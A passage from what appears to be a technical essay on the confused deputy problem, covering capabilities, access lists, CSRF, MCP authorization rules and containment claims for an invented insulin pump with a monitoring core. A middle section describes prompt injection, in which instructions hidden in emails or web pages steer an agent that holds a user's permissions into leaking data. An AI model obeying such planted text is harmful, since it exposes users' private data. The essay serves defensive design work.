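Hardy considers several ways to patch the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX either, since some users might have legitimate access to that directory. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

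A narrower license, letting the compiler write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX, would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file.

Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was originally correct. It became wrong when his team gave the compiler the license, although nobody had changed that code. Whenever a component gains a permission, a reviewer should therefore recheck every request it accepts.

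### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through, so nobody has to choose a key. On Unix systems, for example, a program asks to open a file by name, and the request succeeds if the program has permission, regardless of why it has that permission.

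At Tymshare, the name BILL came from the user and the permission to write to it came from the compiler. The operating system combined the two, which neither Hardy's team nor the compiler's developers had intended. The compiler could not prevent this because it had no way to specify which permission the system should apply.

Hardy's team first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and the user's. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the user's authority, and a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and resources other than files also needed protection. By Hardy's count, the rule for whether a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

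### Passing the name and the permission together

Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would work as follows:

1. The people who install the compiler give it a capability for STAT.
2. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it.
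3. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output.
4. A user without a capability for BILL has nothing to pass to the compiler. Knowing the file's name does not help, because the compiler does not accept names.

The compiler no longer needs a list of sensitive files, and Tymshare could add files to SYSX without changing it.

Similarly, a Unix program that launches the compiler can open the output file with the user's permission and pass the compiler the file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Miller and colleagues regard file descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities.

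The compiler still has to use each capability for its intended purpose. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can become a confused deputy again if it tries all its capabilities until one works.

Miller and colleagues explain how an owner can revoke a capability that another program already holds, which critics often claim is impossible. The owner gives the other program access to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the real resource, and later switches the forwarder off. An aircraft designer could use a forwarder to give a maintenance program access to an actuator while the aircraft is on the ground, and cut off that access before takeoff.

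Hardy reports that his company's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent conventional ones and performed very well, but he gives no measurements. He also warns that in some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms, the combined disadvantages of both outweighed the combined advantages. That is a serious limitation for most engineers, who have to work with an existing operating system.

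### Whether access lists can do the same job

The usual alternative is an access control list, which records who may use a resource. Its defenders can reply that Hardy's operating system should have checked the user's identity as well as the compiler's.

This works if the system can determine whose permissions to check for each request. It cannot always require both the user and the compiler to have permission, because the compiler must be able to update STAT for users who are not allowed to write to it themselves. The compiler therefore has to indicate whose authority it is using to open each file, as switching hats allowed it to do.

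Authority is harder to check when a request passes through more components. Suppose a customer asks a travel site to book a hotel and save the invoice in the customer's online storage. The hotel supplies a file name for the invoice, and the travel site passes it to the storage service with proof of the customer's identity. If the hotel supplies the name of the customer's tax return, the storage service allows the file to be overwritten because the customer has permission to do so. The storage service has no information showing that the hotel chose the name.

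Tyler Close argues in *ACLs Don't* (2009) that access lists cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information gets lost as messages pass between them. With a capability, the customer would give the travel site permission to create one new invoice file, and the hotel could not extend that permission to the tax return through its choice of file name.

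Close's argument is convincing for access lists that record only identities. Services could also track who supplied each part of a request, but every service in the chain would have to preserve that record.

### Web browsers and cloud accounts

Cross-site request forgery is a confused deputy attack on the web. When someone logs in to a bank, the bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. If the person then visits a hostile page, that page can make the browser send a request to the bank. The browser attaches the cookie, so the bank treats the request as the customer's. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues (2013), in *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, attribute these attacks to ambient authority in browsers.

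The bank needs to check whether its own page or another site's page caused the request. Stronger passwords would not help, because the bank already identifies the customer correctly. In a common defence, the bank puts a secret random value in its own forms and rejects requests without it. The hostile page cannot read the value, so it cannot build an acceptable request. The secret works somewhat like a capability, because the request has to include something that only the bank's page supplied.

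Czeskis and colleagues found that existing defences were incomplete or hard to deploy, and proposed a scheme that removes ambient authority for participating sites. Partial fixes can move the problem elsewhere. In a discussion of web standards, Miller objected that one proposal "merely postpones it one level". For example, if a bank accepts requests from a trusted partner's site, an attacker may be able to confuse the partner instead.

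Carrying an identity does solve one version of this problem in cloud computing. Suppose a company audits its customers' cloud accounts, and each customer has given it permission to read their account. A dishonest customer signs up and enters another customer's account name. The auditor uses its own valid permission to read that account and shows the results to the dishonest customer.

To prevent this, the auditor assigns each customer an identifier and includes it in every request it makes for that customer. Each customer then configures the cloud service to accept the auditor's requests only if they contain the right identifier. When the dishonest customer enters someone else's account name, the auditor's request still contains the dishonest customer's own identifier, so the cloud service rejects it. The identifier does not have to be secret, but customers must not be able to choose it.

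### A formal test of capabilities

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, examined how far capabilities prevent confused deputy attacks. They modelled a small programming language in which an attacker's code runs alongside trusted code, and gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

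Let $r$ be a memory location the attacker wants to change, and $V_a(r)$ its final value after the attacker runs code $a$. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every such $r$ and $a$, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The attacker has no influence on the result, so $V_{a'}(r) = V_a(r)$ for any other attacker code $a'$.
- The attacker could have written $V_a(r)$ to $r$ without the trusted code's help.

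Capabilities stop the attack on Hardy's compiler, in which the attacker supplies a reference to the protected resource, but not attacks in which the trusted code already has permission and the attacker influences how it uses that permission. In one example, trusted code reads a number from a location the attacker can write to and copies it to one the attacker cannot write to. In another, it writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls.

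Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks only under severe restrictions. Roughly, the trusted code must not hold permission to write to anything the attacker wants to change but cannot write to directly. They admit this makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes, since a deputy exists to use permissions its requesters lack.

Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value with the trust level of the least trusted source that influenced it. The system then refuses to write low-trust values to highly trusted locations.

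| Method | Attacks that it stops | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The attacker supplies a reference to a resource they may not use | In the model, the system checks every value the code computes or receives |
| Tracking of copied values | Trusted code also copies an attacker's value into a protected location | Misses influence through a choice, as with 41 and 42 |
| Full tracking | All confused deputy attacks in the model | Must also follow every branch and loop, which is much less efficient |

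The tracking methods add provenance to ordinary access control. This partly supports the defenders of access lists, because access control can prevent these attacks if the system keeps enough information about where each value came from.

Stricter checks also block harmless programs, and Rajani and colleagues give examples for both capabilities and the simpler form of tracking. Some influence is intentional. For example, the bill for using a compiler may depend on the size of the user's source file, so the user has to be able to affect the billing file indirectly. Developers can mark such code as an exception, but the definition then no longer covers it, so a reviewer has to check separately that the exception allows only legitimate bills.

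### AI agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a web browser, on a user's behalf. It often has the user's permissions while reading text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in that text, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". According to NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, developers are trying to mark which text is data and to train models to prioritize instructions over it, but the models do not inherently distinguish between the two. Hardy's compiler could have kept its two purposes separate if the operating system had allowed it, but nobody can rely on a language model to keep instructions separate from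 data.

Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. An MCP client is the part of the AI application that makes requests, and an MCP server offers it tools. Clients use access tokens to prove they have permission.

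The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, has several rules against confused deputies:

- A server must reject any token that was not issued specifically for it.
- If the server needs another service, it must use a separate token and must not forward the client's.
- Some servers use a single identity with an outside service on behalf of many clients. They must get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

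The last rule is necessary because the outside service may remember that the user approved the server. If the user is not asked separately about a new client, a hostile client could use an approval the user gave for a different one. In its authorization rules, Model Context Protocol (2026) also advises servers to state which permissions a task needs, so that clients do not request more.

Servers may give a client a handle, such as a shopping cart number, to include in later requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends checking that the handle belongs to the user who presents it. This rule is sensible, though it seems to contradict the idea of capabilities, because a handle travels as ordinary data and an attacker might obtain or guess it. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate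 from data, so programs cannot pass them on as text.

These rules control which program can use which permission, but they do not show whether the user or a stranger's web page prompted the agent's request. An agent that follows instructions in a malicious email may present a valid token to the right server, and every access check will pass, as the checks did at Tymshare.

### Limiting what an agent can do

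In a post on how servers describe their tools, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the project treats the risk as a property of the whole session. A tool that searches email may be harmless by itself but dangerous alongside one that can post to the web, and testing each server separately would not reveal that danger.

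As a defence, the application running the agent can treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, then block any action that could send data out or ask the user to approve it. This resembles the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied, but it labels the whole session instead of each value. It does not require the model to recognise an attack, but it interferes with harmless work. After reading one stranger's email, the agent may need approval even to send a reply that the user dictated.

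To apply such a rule, the application has to know what each tool does. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only, destructive, or able to interact with the outside world. These labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The project therefore recommends network controls or sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach, to guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. Such controls are reliable if they block all outside communication, but the agent then cannot send email or post online.

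People may also decline safeguards that slow them down. The project reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, offers a read-only mode, but only about 17 per cent of users turn it on. This figure does not measure how many attacks the mode prevents.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That is true inside the model, which may mix the user's instructions with a stranger's, but developers can still use the idea behind capabilities outside it. If an agent only has to summarise one document, they can give it access to only that document and no means of sending anything. A malicious instruction could then spoil the summary but could not make the agent email the user's files.

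Some risk remains whenever an agent needs all three abilities to do its job. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Engineers making a containment claim should therefore assume the agent may request anything its permissions allow. If one of those requests could cause the hazard, something outside the model has to block it.

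### Authorised requests that are still unsafe

Capabilities do not prevent a harmful change when the requester already has permission to make it. Rajani and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy excludes this case, because the requester could have made the change directly. At Tymshare, for example, a billing clerk with a capability for BILL could have passed it to the compiler by mistake as the debugging file, and the compiler would have used the clerk's authority to overwrite the billing information.

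A flight management system may have permission to set an autopilot's target altitude and still send the wrong one. Pilots have the authority to select reverse thrust, but that does not make it safe to open the reversers in flight. The component that carries out the request still has to check the data it receives and confirm that the command is safe at that moment.

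## Deciding how much credit a partition deserves

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood, so many wear a pump that injects it. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) point out in *GlucOS* that too much insulin can kill a person in hours and too little in days, and that nobody can remove insulin once a pump has delivered it.

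The following pump is invented, but it is small enough to put through every check:

- An assured core has its own partition on the pump's processor and drives the motor. It cuts any request for more than 3 units of insulin down to 3 units.
- A less assured app on the wearer's phone reads a glucose sensor, calculates doses and sends requests by radio. The pump's radio software runs in a second partition.
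- The core reads the same sensor and refuses a dose if glucose is below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), the usual threshold for dangerously low glucose.

Suppose the wearer needs 1 unit an hour between meals, and each extra unit lowers their glucose by 30 mg/dL. The makers claim that an error in the app cannot cause an overdose, because the core is isolated and caps every dose.

### What the checks find

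The partition stops the app from changing the 3-unit limit or taking the core's processor time. But the core and the radio share a battery, and a real recall shows the danger of that. In 2024, an iPhone app for the t:slim X2 insulin pump began to crash and restart repeatedly. Although the app ran on a separate computer, the restarts drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. CNN (2024) reported 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April. The US Food and Drug Administration put the recall in its most serious class. In August, the maker warned that the first corrected version of the app might not have stopped the problem, and released another.

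The remaining checks find these hazards:

If five requests for 3 units arrive within an hour, the cap allows each one, but together they deliver 15 units. By the wearer's figures, that is enough to lower glucose by 450 mg/dL, far more than the blood normally contains. Insulin can take six hours to absorb fully, so glucose may still be above 70 mg/dL when the fifth request arrives.

Even one permitted dose can be dangerous at the wrong moment. If the wearer's glucose is 100 mg/dL and they are not about to eat, 3 units would lower it towards 10.

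If the app and the core share a sensor that reads 250 mg/dL when the true value is 100, the app requests insulin and the core approves it, because both use the wrong number.

**Mixed units.** Some countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and 1 mmol/L is 18 mg/dL. The wearer's setting of 30 mg/dL per unit of insulin is therefore 1.67 mmol/L. At 115 mg/dL, with a target of 100, the right dose is

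$$\frac{115-100}{30} = 0.5 \text{ units}.$$

If the app uses 1.67 for the setting but leaves the rest in mg/dL, it requests 9 units, which is 18 times the right dose. The core cuts this to 3 units, still six times the right dose. A range check on the glucose reading would not catch the error, because the reading is correct.

The core accepts requests from every app that has paired with the pump, including one on a phone the wearer has given away. It uses its authority to run the motor for any of them, much as the Tymshare compiler Hardy described used its license for its users.

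The cap only limits doses, so it can't prevent insulin from being withheld if the app stops sending requests. Insulin may also fail to reach the body after the core has commanded it. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists kinked, blocked, leaking and dislodged tubing as causes.

The makers gave the app a low assurance level because they expected the core to catch its errors. The core does catch a single request for 20 units. But the app can kill the wearer with smaller requests, so the low level is not justified.

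### Choosing remedies

Limiting the total dose, for example to 6 units in any two hours, would guard against repeated doses. But a large meal might need 10 units, and refusing them would leave the wearer's glucose too high. The core must also keep its record of past doses when it restarts. If it loses the record and resets the total to zero, the app can request the full limit again. If it treats the limit as used up, it may withhold insulin for two hours. Trains on the Cambrian line lost their speed restrictions after a similar loss of data during a restart.

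Venugopalan and colleagues built a more flexible limit into GlucOS, a real insulin delivery system. An untrusted machine learning model predicts the wearer's needs, while a simple model inside the trusted core calculates a dose from only current glucose and the insulin still active in the body. Every five minutes, the core adds up how far the predictive model's doses have exceeded the simple model's over the past three hours. It caps this excess at three hours' worth of background insulin, which would be 3 units for the invented wearer. If the predictive model expects a meal that never comes, the glucose the body steadily produces over the next three hours should offset the surplus insulin.

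They tested this on 21 simulated patients with a model that requested ten times the right dose. The patients' time in the healthy range fell from 88 per cent to zero without the limit, but only to 78 per cent with it. A good model lost little performance under the limit, keeping patients in range 87 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the simple model alone. The tests covered extreme attacks but not subtle ones, and only one real person used the full system to deliver insulin. Still, a limit like this is probably the best remedy for the invented pump, with larger doses allowed if the wearer approves them.

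To avoid relying on one shared sensor, the wearer could add a second of a different make, though this adds expense and puts another device on the skin. If the two disagree, the core should give no extra insulin until the wearer does a finger-prick test. Waiting for the test creates more chances to withhold a dose that the wearer needs. Two sensors under the same skin may also share some errors.

GlucOS has a simpler check that compares the measured change in glucose with the change its core predicts. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than predicted, the core stops insulin. If the discrepancy lasts two hours, the core alerts the user and hands over control. In 90 days of one person's data, the discrepancy was present 9 per cent of the time but never lasted longer than 65 minutes. In the week that the researchers reviewed with him, exercise explained all five episodes of half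 an hour or more. This check can reveal a pump injecting into a vein, but it would miss a sensor that always reads 50 mg/dL too high, because the measured changes would still be correct.

Typed units would prevent the 18-fold error in calculations, because the software would store "30 mg/dL" instead of "30" and would not combine it with a value in mmol/L until it had converted one of them. But the makers would have to update the app and the pump together, and an old app that stopped working could leave someone without insulin. Typed units also can't catch a wrong unit entered by the wearer, or a mistake outside the software, such as filling the pump with the wrong strength of insulin. Most pumps expect a standard strength called U100. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* warns that confusing it with U200, which is twice as strong,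 could double the dose. With U200 in the cartridge, the core's 3-unit cap would allow 6 units.

To control who can request insulin, the core could accept automatic requests from one chosen app and require the wearer to approve any larger dose on the pump itself. Each approval would expire after five minutes and cover only one dose, up to a stated amount, so a repeated message couldn't deliver the dose twice. Wearers would have to press a button at every large meal, and they may stop reading what they approve. A wearer whose phone breaks would have no automatic doses until they authorised another phone.

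The makers could avoid many of these hazards by removing remote dosing, so that the app only displayed information. The core would stay small, but the wearer would lose automatic adjustments while asleep. It seems better to remove only the app's ability to change dosing settings. Wearers change settings much less often than they take insulin, and can enter them on the pump.

Finally, the core should deliver background insulin by itself when the app stops sending commands, and sound an alarm when it refuses a dose or the battery runs low. The insulin control app described in *Security, extensibility, and redundancy in the Metabolic Operating System (2024)* similarly sets the pump to safe defaults in case communication fails. But background insulin is dangerous when glucose is already falling, and stopping it is dangerous when glucose is high, so no default is safe for long and someone eventually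 has to respond to the alarm.

### How much the core grows

These remedies move work from the app into the core. The line counts here are invented:

| Duty in the core | Lines of code | What the duty depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cap each dose and drive the motor | 200 | The motor |
| Keep a record of doses | 200 | A clock, and memory that survives a restart |
| Calculate a basic dose and compare two sensors | 500 | Both sensors and the wearer's settings |
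| Check units and settings | 100 | What the wearer entered |
| Check permission for each request | 300 | Secret keys and the pump's button |
| Deliver background insulin and sound alarms | 200 | The battery, and someone who hears the alarm |

The core grows from 200 lines to 1,500, and the makers must repeat the checks for everything in the last column. A clock that jumps forward three hours, for example, would clear the dose limit.

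GlucOS grew in the same way. Its developers first put low-glucose alerts in a separate app that needed an internet connection. The alerts stopped when one participant went canoeing and lost the connection, so they moved the alerts into the core. They also let the core cancel a dose directly, in case a faulty pump driver (the software that translates commands for the pump) dropped the cancellation.

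The researchers kept larger components out of the trusted core, which has about 5,100 lines of code. The pump driver, with 14,500 lines, is outside the core, and the core checks the driver's messages against the core's own commands. In tests on a pump attached to a stuffed animal, the core detected every command that the researchers made the driver add, drop or change. They also reduced one dosing function to 25 lines, compared with 1,192 in an earlier open-source system. A core can therefore gain new functions and stay fairly small, but only if its developers keep simplifying it.

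### What the partition is worth

The pump's makers claimed too much, but their partition is still valuable. Rushby describes one benefit as "preservation of prior properties", meaning that adding a component to a partitioned system does not invalidate what engineers have already established about the others. If engineers have proved that the core keeps to its dose limit whatever requests it receives, they can update the app every week, or let the wearer choose a different one, without repeating the proof.

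This works only for properties that the core can guarantee whatever input it receives. The engineers cannot prove in this way that glucose will stay above 70 mg/dL, because that also depends on the sensors, the wearer's body and what the wearer eats.

A partition also lets designers keep the core simple, and a simple monitor can support a stronger claim about reliability than a second complex program. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain why in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free. The other was hard-wired and much simpler.

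Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which its design would make it fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so the simple channel must be imperfect.
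3. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
4. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. If $p_A$ is known, that fact gives no further information about whether the complex channel will fail this time, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

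The result is

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

Eckhardt and Lee showed that the same inputs can be hard for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple channel has any fault, instead of its failure rate.

In practice, assessors do not know either number exactly, and a doubt about the shared requirements should make them less confident in both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for causes that could defeat both channels. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is

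$$10^{-5} + 10^{-3}\times10^{-2} = 2\times10^{-5}.$$

Improving both channels to $10^{-4}$ would reduce the product to $10^{-8}$, but the total would stay just above $10^{-5}$ because of the shared causes.

### Applying the bound to a monitor

The pump's core is closer to what Littlewood and Rushby call a monitored architecture. One component does the work, and a simpler one blocks it if it breaks a safety rule. Let $F_A$ be the rate at which the working component becomes dangerous, and $M_1$ the rate of failures in anything it shares with the monitor, such as a sensor. The rate of dangerous failures that the monitor misses is then at most

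$$M_1 + F_A \times p_B.$$

Suppose the app would cause an overdose once in 1,000 hours if nothing stopped it, and the core has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The product is one overdose in a million hours. But if the shared sensor misleads both of them once in 10,000 hours, the total is

$$10^{-4} + 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-4}.$$

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sensor, so more work on the partition or the core's code would barely reduce it. If a second sensor cut the shared failures to $10^{-5}$ and the extra code doubled the core's chance of imperfection, the total would fall to $1.2\times10^{-5}$, about an eighth of its current value. These figures are invented, but they show that a larger core is worth having when the addition removes more risk than the extra code introduces.

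Littlewood and Rushby present their results as a formal basis for the aviation rules that pair a Level C component with a Level A monitor.

### When the bound does not hold

The bound assumes that the monitor checks the right property. Even a core that always limits each dose to 3 units does not protect against five doses. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines flight 903 in 1997, on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a data bus fault. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the bus, which blanked the main displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor followed its rule correctly, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a bus fault.

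That accident also illustrates a second kind of failure, in which a monitor intervenes when it should not. The product $F_A \times p_B$ does not cover this. In a nuclear plant, an unnecessary shutdown is expensive but usually safe. The pump has no comparable safe state, because blocking insulin is safe only for a while. When a false alarm has serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest requiring a much smaller chance that the monitor can raise one, such as $10^{-6}$, unless testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would seldom do so. The pump's makers would therefore need separate evidence that the core does not block necessary doses.

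The value of $p_B$ is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible for thoroughly verified software, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A proof of correctness is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. The GlucOS team found nine bugs through formal verification. The core algorithms were correct, and the bugs were in apparently less critical parts such as user settings. The team verified a version in one programming language and translated it by hand into another, which could introduce new errors.

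In *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, Popov (2021) found that the method may also become too optimistic when assessors update their estimates after seeing failures, though it stays conservative if they have seen none. The third step of the argument assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. If the complex channel fails once and the simple one works, the assumption implies that the simple channel is perfect, which one success does not prove. Phone apps fail often, so the pump's makers should not use the bound to count each app failure that the core handles as evidence that the core has no faults.

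### Wording the claim

According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA asks infusion pump makers for a safety case, made up of a claim, an argument for it and supporting evidence. A containment claim can follow the same pattern if it states exactly what the core guarantees and what that guarantee depends on.

In *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024) ask NASA's designers for something similar, called a failure hypothesis. The hypothesis lists how many components may fail, in what ways, and what the design assumes about detecting and recovering from those failures. They warn that designers sometimes consider only benign failures, such as a component stopping, and overlook failures such as a component acting when it should not. They also note that engineers usually ignore data connections when they define fault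 containment regions, so a claim that two components are in separate regions does not address bad data passing between them.

A general form of words is:

> [The assured core] will maintain [a stated property] regardless of what [the less assured component] sends or when. This prevents [the hazard] as long as [the assumptions] are true. The claim does not cover [the remaining hazards].

For the improved pump, this becomes:

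> The pump will deliver no more than 3 units above what the core calculates in any three hours, whatever the phone app requests and whenever it does so, unless the wearer approves more on the pump. This prevents the app from causing a fatal overdose as long as:
>
> - no software outside the core can delay the core or change its code, settings or dose record;
> - the clock is correct, and the dose record survives a restart;
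> - at least one of the two glucose sensors is accurate, and the core gives no extra insulin when they disagree;
> - the settings are right for this wearer, who can safely absorb 3 extra units;
> - the cartridge contains U100 insulin, and the motor delivers the amount commanded.
>
> The claim does not cover doses that the wearer approves by mistake, or insulin that the pump fails to deliver.

The makers need evidence for each assumption and someone responsible for checking it again after a change. A new sensor, a stronger insulin or an update to the core would affect the claim, but a new app would not. The makers also need a second claim for withheld insulin, stating how long the pump can go without delivering any before it sounds an alarm, and who is expected to respond.
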